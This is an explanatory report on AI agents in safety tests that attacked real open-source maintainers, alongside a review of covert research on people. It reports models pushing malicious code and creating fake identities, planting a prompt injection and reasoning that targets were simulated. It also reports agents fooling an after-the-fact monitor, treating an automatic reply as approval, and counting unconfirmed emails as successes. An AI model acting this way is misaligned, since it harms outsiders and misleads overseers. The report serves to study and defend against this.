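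All seven models in the main comparison except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the model said and what it did in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Models that gave up the attack usually didn't undo their earlier actions. In July, those actions included a bug report containing a prompt injection, which could still have affected the maintainer's AI tools after the agent had stopped the attack.

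### The evidence for "motivated reasoning"

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 mistook a stranger for part of an exercise because it was drawn towards whatever conclusion let it continue with its task, not simply because it got a fact wrong. They call this "motivated reasoning", psychologists' term for people's tendency to believe what suits them.

The researchers began with the arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and identified 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. The most common relied on a project file that guides an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that a responsible exercise would never direct it at a real stranger, so this stranger had to be staged. That argument is circular, because nobody had directed it at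 the stranger. In some answers, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence that the world was fake, although the year really was 2026.

Mythos 5 gave more of these bad arguments than any other model tested, including less capable models from Anthropic, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the arguments supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues see this one-sidedness as a sign of bias, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Because the maintainer was real, even a careless reasoner with no bias would need bad arguments mainly to defend the wrong answer, that the maintainer was simulated.

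The way the answers changed during an attack is harder to explain as carelessness. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 the same questions after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, and the more invalid arguments it gave. But Opus 5 judged that the results Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the runs, neutral in six, and evidence for a link in only one. Opus 5 had also written those results, so this was not an independent check.

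Anthropic found further evidence in a different set of incidents that it assessed in September 2026. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a test, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the agent had received, one at a time and without the task history. The copies were much more likely than the agent had been to recognise a real system. The model evidently judged the results better when it had no attack to continue, although the missing history may also have made a difference.

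In July, Anthropic said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. It now blames the attacks on biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

The cause of the bias is uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions because it rewarded finishing tasks, but they don't have detailed information about the training. Anthropic, which does, found examples of biased reasoning in its training records but could not identify a single cause. The rate did not rise as training went on, which is evidence against the simplest form of this explanation.

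An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead the monitors meant to catch it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning after the event and found that it would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted the agent's reasoning that the target was simulated. Newer monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic's September assessment found that, in those incidents, its models had not tried to work with other agents or to conceal evidence of what they had done. In AISI's test, however, an agent invited others to cooperate and used false identities to deceive people. Anthropic's separate assessment of that test, published in October, called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

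### One hundred scenarios and eight models

The replay measured what models do when they take over an attack that is already under way. To find out how often they start one, AISI used a language model to write 100 scenarios. In each, the agent has a hacking challenge with a defined target, a summary of earlier failed attempts, and what looks like a working internet connection. The researchers counted how often the agent attacked an unrelated open-source project.

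| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempt to deliver harmful code | Main reason the model gave for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
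| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful, and it didn't attack in the replay either. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be too difficult, and it often continued the attack in the replay, where the agent already had a GitHub account and a target. Its zero may reflect a lack of skill, in which case a more capable model with the same inclinations would behave worse.

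The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low. It wrote so much while reasoning that it ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs, and it had created a fake identity in 27% of them.

None of these percentages measures how often such behaviour occurs in everyday use. The researchers told the model that wrote the scenarios which situations tend to bring it out, and they wanted to study agents that had run out of legitimate options. An agent asked to fix an ordinary bug has much less reason to attack anyone.

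The rates also vary widely between tests. Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, tried to deliver harmful code in only one of its 300 runs in this test, but it often continued the attack in the replay. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was the most likely to attack in all three tests, so that ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

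### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of the task

AISI had already used these scenarios to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), published in September, gives the full results and puts Astra's rate at 29%, based on five runs of each scenario. The October study reported 32% from three runs of each. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of three percentage points.

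Astra used a wider range of methods than Mythos 5 had in July. In some runs it sent harmless contributions before the malicious one, as Jia Tan did at xz, but much faster. Many runs ended while it was still trying to create an account, so longer runs might have produced a higher rate.

The instructions in these scenarios listed the networks the agent could attack, but did not explicitly prohibit everything else. Souly and colleagues tested whether this mattered in the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. With the usual instructions, Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 26 of 50 runs (52%). When they added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it tried in 4 of 49 runs (8%).

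One sentence, which testers can easily include, prevented most of the attacks. The July instructions had a similar gap, so clearer wording might have prevented some of what happened to the maintainer. But even with the extra sentence, Astra attacked in about one in twelve runs of these difficult scenarios.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked its operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the software always replied, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is better, but it only protects outsiders if somebody can refuse. The operator of the matplotlib agent had also removed that protection by telling the agent to respond without asking.

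OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, but AISI found that Astra attacked outside projects about five times as often as Sol. Both can be true because OpenAI summarised many kinds of test, while AISI measured one kind of attack in scenarios chosen to provoke it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

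### Models that suspect a simulation or a test

Simulation awareness, a model's stated belief that its surroundings or tool results are simulated, can make the model look more dangerous than it is. An agent that correctly concludes there is no maintainer may attack when it would otherwise have held back. The measured attack rate can also be too low, because a model may behave better than usual if it suspects a test of its alignment, which AISI defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits.

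In the 100-scenario study, Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the other models in less than 10%. The results were in fact fabricated, and Astra sometimes gave the simulation as its reason for attacking. Its 32% attack rate could therefore be well above its rate against real projects. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main replay results for this reason.

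Souly and colleagues still consider its behaviour dangerous. Within a single run, Astra often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target that it had called probably real. Some of the errors it claimed to find did not exist. For example, it called a 64-character string fake because it had counted only 63 characters. This suggests that Astra may at times have been looking for an excuse, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. The attacks also broke the limits of the task whether or not the targets were real.

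A model's belief that it is in a simulation also does not protect a maintainer if the belief can be wrong. In July, Mythos 5 said that its target was simulated when it was actually writing to a real person. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of traffic from models working inside the company, which shows that models can suspect a simulation during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model says that nothing is real.

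This objection applies less to the results for Mythos 5. It rarely said that its tool results were fabricated, and it mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, so it may have suspected a test more often than its written reasoning showed.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5 did, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often, so the main doubt is whether their good results would carry over to real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. Anthropic attributes at least some of the progress to changes in training. It found that biased reasoning had become less common across its released models, and that adding more alignment exercises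 to training reduced such reasoning on a separate test.

These views are compatible, although XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents them as a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic. The same training could improve a model's conduct and also teach it what a test looks like. Anthropic's experiment is some evidence that the conduct itself improved, but a model might have recognised that the separate test was also a test. More realistic simulations would help to separate the two effects, as would records of what the newer models do in real work when they have run out of permitted options.

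Anthropic is cautious about its own simulations too. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They might have stopped if the environment had been real. But Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation before it uploaded a package to the real PyPI.

### Willingness to attack and ability to resist

These experiments measure how willing an agent is to attack a maintainer, but not how well a human maintainer would resist, because a language model, Opus 5, plays the maintainer. It accepted Astra's harmful code in some runs and refused it in others, but those decisions may be a poor guide to how a human volunteer would react.

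Opus 5 also had a description of each scenario, so it had advance notice of the attack. In July, Sinan Can Demir began to doubt his own correct conclusion when two accounts contradicted him. A model already informed that the accounts are false has no reason for such doubt. AISI sensibly counted how often agents tried to deliver harmful code, and did not use the simulated maintainers' decisions to estimate how often real maintainers would merge it.

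The risk to a project depends on how often the agent attacks and how many harmful patches the reviewers catch. In the earlier worked example, two independent reviewers who each caught 90% of harmful patches let through 1% of them, while a single reviewer who caught 60% let through 40%. If an agent attacks each project in 60% of its runs, with one attempt per run, harmful code gets into the project with two reviewers in 0.6% of runs and into the other in 24%, which is 40 times as often.

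An agent's willingness to attack unprompted also matters less when a person wants the attack to happen. Someone like Jia Tan would instruct an agent to deceive the maintainer, and could choose a model that obeys. The newer models seldom attacked on their own initiative, but AISI did not test whether they would refuse such an order. If they were given one, a project's protection would depend on the model refusing, the model's misuse filters and the people who review the code. Only experiments with human reviewers can show how much protection reviewers provide.

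## Other experiments on people who had not agreed to take part

Others experimented on people without asking them, both before and after the Minnesota researchers did. In 2018 another group of academics sent programmers patches from a bot disguised as a junior colleague. In 2021 researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities posed as invented people and sent websites questions about privacy law. From November 2024 a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum. In December 2025 AI agents in a public demonstration sent unwanted thank-you emails to well-known programmers. The emails made people angry even though the agents identified themselves as AI.

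### Repairnator and the invented Luc Esape

Repairnator was a bot that watched the automated tests of open-source Java projects on GitHub and, when a test failed, tried to produce a patch before any human did. In *Repairnator patches programs automatically*, Monperrus, Urli and colleagues (2019) asked whether such patches could be "human-competitive", meaning that the bot had to be faster than the project's own developers and a developer had to think the patch good enough to merge.

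The developers who received the bot's patches thought a person called Luc Esape had written them. The researchers had given Luc a GitHub account and a profile picture, and presented him as a software engineer in their laboratory. They cited earlier research which found that people accept contributions from bots less readily than identical ones from humans, and concluded that they could test their hypothesis only by hiding that the patches came from a bot.

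Between January and June 2018 the bot processed 6,173 failures and drafted 102 patches. A team member checked each promising patch to avoid wasting developers' time, and the team sent 12, of which developers merged five. The first merge came 35 minutes after the team's check, and the developer thanked Luc but was puzzled: "I thought I already fixed this". The other seven failed because the project's owner either never answered or wanted further changes, which the bot couldn't make.

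The team later revealed Luc's real identity on each pull request "for sake of ethics", according to an earlier version of the paper, *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2018). Neither version mentions an ethics board or a complaint from a developer.

The false name did raise legal questions. One patch went to Ditto, a project of the Eclipse Foundation, which accepts code only from people who have signed its licence agreement. A Ditto developer pointed this out to Luc. A bot can't sign an agreement, and the researchers wondered who owned its patch and who was responsible for it. The developer eventually thanked Luc for "going through the Eclipse process" and merged the patch. Somebody had evidently met the foundation's requirement, but Monperrus and colleagues do not explain how.

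### Privacy questions from invented people

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask companies for the data held about them. Ross Teixeira and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton and Gunes Acar of Radboud wanted to know how websites handled such requests, whether sites gave the same rights to people living elsewhere, and how they checked who was asking.

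According to the study's web page, by Mayer and colleagues, an automated system searched each website for the right contact address. If the match was uncertain, the system sent nothing. If it was fairly certain, the system sent emails that asked questions and described the study. One such email, from Princeton University (2021), opens by introducing the senders as researchers. If the match was very certain, the system sent one or several emails that imitated questions from real users.

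MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that the imitation emails didn't mention Princeton or any research. According to Domain Name Wire, many site owners took the emails for a veiled threat, partly because the messages ended with a timeline. The team wrote on its web page that it knew of no adverse consequences for a site that ignored the emails, but a site owner who expected a lawsuit had no reason to look for it.

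Princeton's ethics board had reviewed an application describing the methods and decided that the study was not research on people. The team explained that the study concerned websites' policies and that the emails did not ask for personal information. Like the Minnesota researchers' defence of their kernel study, this explanation leaves out the person who reads the email, who may also own the site if it is small.

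The team stopped sending emails on 15 December 2021. Mayer added a personal note three days later, according to dated notices in Princeton University's *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation*. He apologised, took responsibility as the senior researcher, and said he was dismayed that the emails "came across as security risks or legal threats". The team then wrote to recipients again to tell them about the study and advise them to disregard the earlier message. On 31 December it deleted all the responses. Mayer also promised to write up the episode as a case study for teaching research ethics.

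### AI-written arguments on Change My View

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft, describes a field experiment that tested whether language models could persuade people on Change My View, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. For the first kind, the models received only the post. For the second, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. In each case the software generated 16 replies, another model picked the best, and the researchers posted it from an account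 that appeared to belong to an ordinary user.

| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, with the author's personal details | 18% |
| AI, with the post only | 17% |
| AI, trained on successful replies | 9% |
| Human baseline | 3% |

These results are less impressive than they look. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded 583 that were later deleted. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rates are too high. The human baseline also includes hurried comments, whereas each AI comment was selected from 16 candidates. These problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the claim that the AI was up to six times as persuasive as humans is less certain than the draft suggests.

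Some of the accounts invented life stories. CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the forum moderators' announcement, lists an AI posing as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to check for harm, so by their account they had approved these. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) examined 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity and about 65% appealed to direct personal experience.

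The users did not know about the experiment while it was running. The researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April, after waiting for the university to answer a complaint. The researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and argued that the lack of earlier field experiments justified it. The moderators rejected this justification and wrote that they would have refused permission if asked.

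### What the Zurich committee had approved

The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university says the committee gave advice that was not legally binding. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

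Following the last piece of advice would have ended the experiment, because the forum prohibits undisclosed AI comments. The researchers admitted breaking that rule and argued that the topic's importance justified it. The moderators also say that the committee had reviewed a plan to use values-based arguments, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

It is also unclear whether the university or the individual researchers were responsible for the study. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that a researcher at the university submitted the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies, the only one with AI bots. The university says this researcher left in September and began the experiment afterwards, so responsibility lies with the researchers. But the researchers had cited the university's approval number when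 they wrote to the moderators, and the committee's chair reported that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. Zurich's data protection commissioner did not know whether to look into the university or individuals.

At first the university defended publication, saying the project "yields important insights" and the risks were minimal. Reddit then banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish and offered a "full and deeply felt apology". The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

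### Thank-you emails from the AI Village

The AI Village is a demonstration by Sage, a non-profit. Its organisers give AI agents computers, email accounts and a shared goal, and let the public watch. Adam Binksmith, one of its creators, has said that the purpose is to see how well agents do real-world tasks, which require some contact with the real world.

On 22 December 2025, ten AI agents had the goal of doing as many "random acts of kindness" as possible by the end of the week. An act was supposed to count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own log, reports that the agents sent hundreds of emails, many of them to open-source developers. (A Claude model summarised the events for the log, so details may be wrong.) But the agents counted each message as an act of kindness once they had verified that it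 was sent. By Christmas Day one agent had counted 157 acts, although the log records only one confirmed positive response, from a person with a chair-caning business.

Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, received an email that day thanking him for decades of work. It was signed "Claude Opus 4.5" and included a notice that the sender was an AI system. Pike responded with a furious public post criticizing AI companies for their spending, for the damage he said they do to the planet and society, and for having their machines thank him for simpler software. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied to the agents with one word, "Stop." Dan Abramov, another well-known programmer, told them that spamming people was not a kindness.

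The organisers already had some warning. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) cites the project's own November post, which described about 300 emails that agents had sent to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most contained errors or inventions, though most also went to addresses the agents had made up. Binksmith conceded that the organisers probably should have acted then. They now told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't written first. When the agents began preparing open-source contributions instead, the organisers also banned GitHub pull requests and comments.

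These rules depend on the agents obeying them. Willison at first thought removing the email accounts would be better, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for another one. AISI had a similar problem seven months later, when its agents used their open internet access to contact strangers.

### Whether the questions required deception

| Experiment | What recipients did not know | Main complaint | Ethics review | Use of the results |
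|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairnator | The sender was a bot | None reported | None mentioned | Published |
| Privacy questions | The senders were invented, for a study | Worry, time and legal costs | Board decided it was not research on people | Responses deleted |
| Change My View | AI wrote the comments and made up the life stories | Deception and manipulation | Committee gave advice, which the researchers partly ignored | Authors did not publish, but others have used the comments |
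| AI Village | The emails said they came from an AI | Unwanted email | None mentioned | Published by the project |

The Repairnator team had less need for a disguise than it thought. If developers judge bots more strictly than people, a merged patch from an openly labelled bot is better evidence of quality than one sent under the name Luc Esape. The disguise only guarded against developers rejecting a good patch because a machine wrote it. The team could also have asked projects in advance whether they would accept a mixture of patches from people and bots without knowing which was which. It sent no matching patches under the bot's own name, so its results don't show whether these developers were prejudiced against bots.

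Mayer's team had a better reason to pose as ordinary users, since a company may answer a professor more carefully than a customer. Researchers often use this "secret shopper" method to study businesses. But the team could have imitated a curious customer without alarming anyone, and the alarm may have spoiled the data. The owner of a small site who had never thought about the law might have invented a procedure on the spot for fear of a lawsuit. Comparing these emails with the openly identified ones could not have shown how much the pretence mattered, because the system assigned the two kinds according to its confidence in the address, not at random.

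On Change My View, some concealment was probably unavoidable. In their draft, the Zurich researchers argue that earlier experiments used artificial settings, often with paid participants who knew researchers were watching. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving anyone who hadn't agreed. That method is much kinder to the users, but it can't show whether a person who has just posted an opinion will change it.

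The false life stories are harder to defend on scientific grounds. A reader may concede a point to a rape survivor out of sympathy, or because a survivor knows things that others don't. The experiment had no group in which the AI argued without inventing a past, so there is no way to tell how much of the persuasion came from the arguments and how much from the lies. The personal profiles contributed little. The AI earned deltas 18% of the time with them and 17% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. 404 Media found that the instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

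The AI Village could have looked for volunteers for its agents to be kind to, because the experiment did not require deception. After the complaints, a member of the public suggested a website where people could ask the agents for help, and the agents built a working prototype within hours.

### Burden and deception as separate complaints

Some recipients of the privacy questions minded the burden more than the pretence. Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) quotes a lawyer with more than ten years' experience in privacy law who saw the value of secret-shopper research, but objected that many businesses would have to pay outside counsel to work out an answer, and that some were "operating on a shoestring budget during a pandemic". Answering a question about a confusing law can take hours, far longer than the minute a shop assistant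 spends on a shopper's question.

The two complaints are still connected, because the pretence created much of the burden. Site owners could have ignored the questions if they had known a university sent them, but could not safely do so when they thought a customer was preparing a legal claim. The follow-up message relieved the worry but came too late for anyone who had already paid a lawyer.

People objected to the AI Village emails even though the agents hid nothing important. Binksmith thought the wasted time would be "pretty minimal", which is surely true for any one recipient. Willison objected that the experiment took time from people who had nothing to do with it, and that contacting a stranger should remain a human decision. Pike was angry mostly because a machine had thanked him, which an estimate of lost time would not have predicted.

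Change My View's users had come to argue, so whom they were arguing with mattered more than the time they spent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University feared for the forum, which depends on people believing that they are talking to each other. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers, especially those who ask first, but that these researchers crossed a line by manipulating its members instead of just observing them.

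Repairnator may have drawn no complaints because it sent only 12 patches, a human had checked each one, and the five that developers merged fixed real failures. The kernel's reviewers also received only a few short patches, but some of those contained planted flaws. However, the only account of how developers reacted to Repairnator comes from its own researchers, who quote the thanks for the merged patches and give little detail about the other seven.

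### What happened to the results

The strength of people's complaints had more effect on whether researchers kept their results than how much the researchers had hidden. The Repairnator team concealed the sender of every patch and published its results without visible trouble. Mayer's team, which had identified itself in some of its emails and consulted its ethics board, discarded all its data. Deleting the responses met the recipients' wishes, but the time and legal fees they had spent then produced no knowledge about privacy practices.

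The moderators of Change My View did not want the Zurich results published, because publication would give other researchers more reason to try the same thing. The researchers withheld the paper, but the draft is still available because Retraction Watch kept a copy. Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the AI comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed later analyzed. They treated their work as exempt from ethics review because it examined only text written by machines. That is reasonable for the analysis itself, which put nobody at new risk, but the comments exist only because of the original experiment.

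In February 2026, AI Village published lessons from its first nine months. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the project running 27 agents for eight hours a day, up from four agents for two hours when it began.

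## Whether testing maintainers covertly can be justified

Researchers normally need people's consent before they experiment on them. An ethics board can waive this requirement, and even allow deception, if a study carries little risk and could not work otherwise. Defenders of covert tests think that studies of how well maintainers protect their users can meet this standard. Critics reply that maintainers have not agreed to take part, that a mistake could harm users who have not agreed either, and that researchers can answer most of the same questions with open methods. The critics are more convincing about tests that nobody in the project knows about. Unannounced tests that maintainers have approved in advance are easier to defend.

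### What counts as research on people

In the United States, federal regulations known as the Common Rule protect research participants. They cover research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, and nearly all American universities use them as a baseline. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information. According to the full definition in Stanford's *Human Subject*, the investigator must either obtain the information "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and study it, or work with private information that identifies the person.

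A study of a process can fall outside the rules because of the words "about whom". A researcher who phones a library to ask about its opening hours interacts with a librarian but learns nothing about the librarian. The Princeton team's questions about websites' privacy policies were arguably of this kind.

The kernel study fits this description less well, because Wu and Lu were observing individual reviewers' decisions. Even if they were interested in kernel review in general and not in any individual, the reviewers could still count as subjects, just as patients do when medical researchers are interested in a disease in general.

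*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded as a guide to research ethics in computing, recommends a broader test of whether a study could harm anyone, including people who are not its subjects. That test would cover the kernel's reviewers and anyone whose computer might run the flawed code.

Deciding that a study falls outside the rules also doesn't make it ethical. *No Humans Here* (Pater, Fiesler and Zimmer, 2022) illustrates this with a memo from an invented ethics board. In the story, a research team decides that collecting public posts from a neighbourhood website is not research on people, and publishes the data. Strangers then use the data to identify and expose the site's users. Pater and colleagues warn that researchers may mistake an exemption for proof that their work raises no ethical concerns.

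Michael Oakes, soon to become Minnesota's interim vice-president for research, defended the university's ethics board. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021) reports that he thought it misguided to apply the board's procedures to computer science experiments and wanted university departments to oversee them. Departments know more about software than ethics boards do, but the heads of Minnesota's computer science department learned the details of the kernel study only on the day of the ban. Their expertise would have helped only if the researchers had been required to consult them first.

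### The usual conditions for deception

*The Menlo Report* sets out four principles, three of which come from a 1979 guide to medical and behavioural research:

- **Respect for persons.** People take part voluntarily, after researchers have told them what is involved. Researchers also respect people who are not the target of a study but feel its effects.
- **Beneficence.** Researchers avoid doing harm, and weigh the probable harms of a study against its probable benefits.
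- **Justice.** Researchers share the burdens and benefits fairly, and do not choose people just because they are convenient.
- **Respect for law and public interest.** Researchers check the law, are open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

The debate about the kernel study focused mostly on consent and harm, but justice matters too. Open-source reviewers are easy to test because they review patches from anyone, while a company's reviewers work in private. If researchers keep testing volunteers because they are easy to test, volunteers will bear the burden of research that companies also use. A researcher could answer that the kernel is a natural choice because so many people depend on it, and *The Menlo Report* accepts choosing subjects to serve the research question.

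Under the Common Rule, as *The Menlo Report* summarises it, an ethics board can waive consent if the study poses minimal risk to the subjects, the waiver does not harm their rights or welfare, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the researchers give the subjects more information afterwards where appropriate.

Defenders of covert tests have a good argument that the tests meet the first waiver condition, minimal risk to subjects. The Common Rule compares a study's risks with those of everyday life, and kernel reviewers read faulty patches all the time, so a few more add little risk. But this condition covers only subjects, and the owner of a server that might run the flawed code is not one. A review board could therefore follow the waiver conditions exactly without considering the people the study could harm most.

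The third condition is harder to meet. Wu and Lu did much of their research using the kernel's public history. To justify the covert part, they would have had to show that no open design could replace it, not just that an open design would be inconvenient.

Debriefing matters more for maintainers than for most people in deceptive studies. *The Menlo Report* says a review board may require debriefing to repair subjects' trust in researchers. It also suggests a possible exception for studies of phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away information such as passwords), because some people might suffer more from learning that researchers had deceived them than from a real fraud. That exception hardly applies to maintainers, who need to know which patches contain planted flaws.

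### What security conferences require

The kernel study helped change how computer security conferences treat ethics. In 2022, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the paper, and the USENIX Security Symposium became the first of the field's four leading conferences to set up research ethics committees. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, nine of whom mentioned the kernel paper when explaining why the field had become more sensitive to ethics. One senior researcher thought the paper had been only "a catalyst" for changes with wider causes.

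Current rules are fairly strict about studies like this one. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires authors who experiment on other people's live systems to describe how they limited harm. Its 2027 call for papers lists wasted staff time and "upsetting or confusing owners, operators, or users" as harms. The kernel's maintainers had complained of wasted time and of being misled.

USENIX published the most detailed guidelines on deception, for its 2026 conference. Participants should normally know a study's purpose and risks. Researchers who deceive them must explain why this was necessary and should generally debrief them, even after a mild deception. Before experimenting on a live service without consent, researchers should consider the human effort it will require and look for other methods, including harder ones. They cannot justify a study just by pointing to a similar earlier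 one, so the kernel study does not serve as a precedent.

None of the conferences treats an ethics board's decision as conclusive. The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) warns that an exemption may not be enough, and ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* describes a board's approval as "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient". USENIX's reason is that these boards are not expected to know computer security research well.

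The conferences still differ in what they require authors to write about ethics. The IEEE symposium requires every author to fill in a field about ethics, ACM CCS requires a section only if a paper raises concerns, and NDSS leaves it optional. USENIX made the section compulsory in 2025. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference then rejected more than 20% of submissions in its first round, mainly because the section was missing. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 conference, makes the section voluntary again but strongly encourages it. Some researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed feared that too many rules would lead authors to have a language model write the section without thinking about the ethics themselves.

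A conference can refuse to publish an unethical study, which gives academics a reason to avoid doing one. But it usually receives the paper after the experiment, when maintainers have already spent time on it and flawed code may have spread. Hantke and colleagues describe proposals for researchers to register their studies in advance or submit them early to a review board shared between institutions. Either would have given someone outside the Minnesota team a chance to object before August 2020. But they would not cover a company or private individual who has no wish to publish at a conference.

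### The case for covert tests

People may behave differently when they know they are being tested. In April 2021, two days after the ban, Jan Engelhardt wrote on the oss-security mailing list that if researchers alert the crowd, "you can no longer observe how the crowd acts in an unalerted state". The effect could be large. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, an instruction to look for security problems raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%. If news of a test had a quarter of that effect, reviewers would catch about 23% of the flaws during the test, nearly twice as many as usual, and the project would look safer than it was.

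Users also have a strong interest in the answer, because millions of them depend on the judgement of a few maintainers and cannot check it themselves. Restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced for a similar reason. They would learn little about what customers normally eat from a kitchen that had a week to prepare.

Attackers don't ask for consent either, and the xz attack showed that somebody was willing to spend more than two years deceiving a maintainer. A covert test would at least end with a warning and a correct fix. A few hours of reviewers' time seems little to give up for finding a weakness before a criminal does. Engelhardt thought that television prank shows, which people tolerate, were a much more severe intrusion, but said this was not meant to encourage the university's conduct.

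A defender can add that maintainers of public projects know some strangers act in bad faith. Checking for this is part of the work they have taken on, so reviewing a patch with a planted flaw requires nothing more of them than reviewing an ordinary one.

### The case against

People can expect something without agreeing to it. People who walk through a crowded station know there may be pickpockets, but they have not agreed to let a researcher take their wallets, even one who plans to return them. Similarly, according to the Linux kernel documentation, developers have agreed to receive patches sent in good faith, but not patches that are flawed on purpose.

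Restaurant inspectors are a poor comparison because they have authority that nobody had given the Minnesota researchers. A public body appoints inspectors, the law limits what they may do, and restaurant owners know to expect inspections. Prank shows are also a poor model, because they usually need the victim's permission before broadcasting, and a failed prank does not put flawed software on a stranger's computer.

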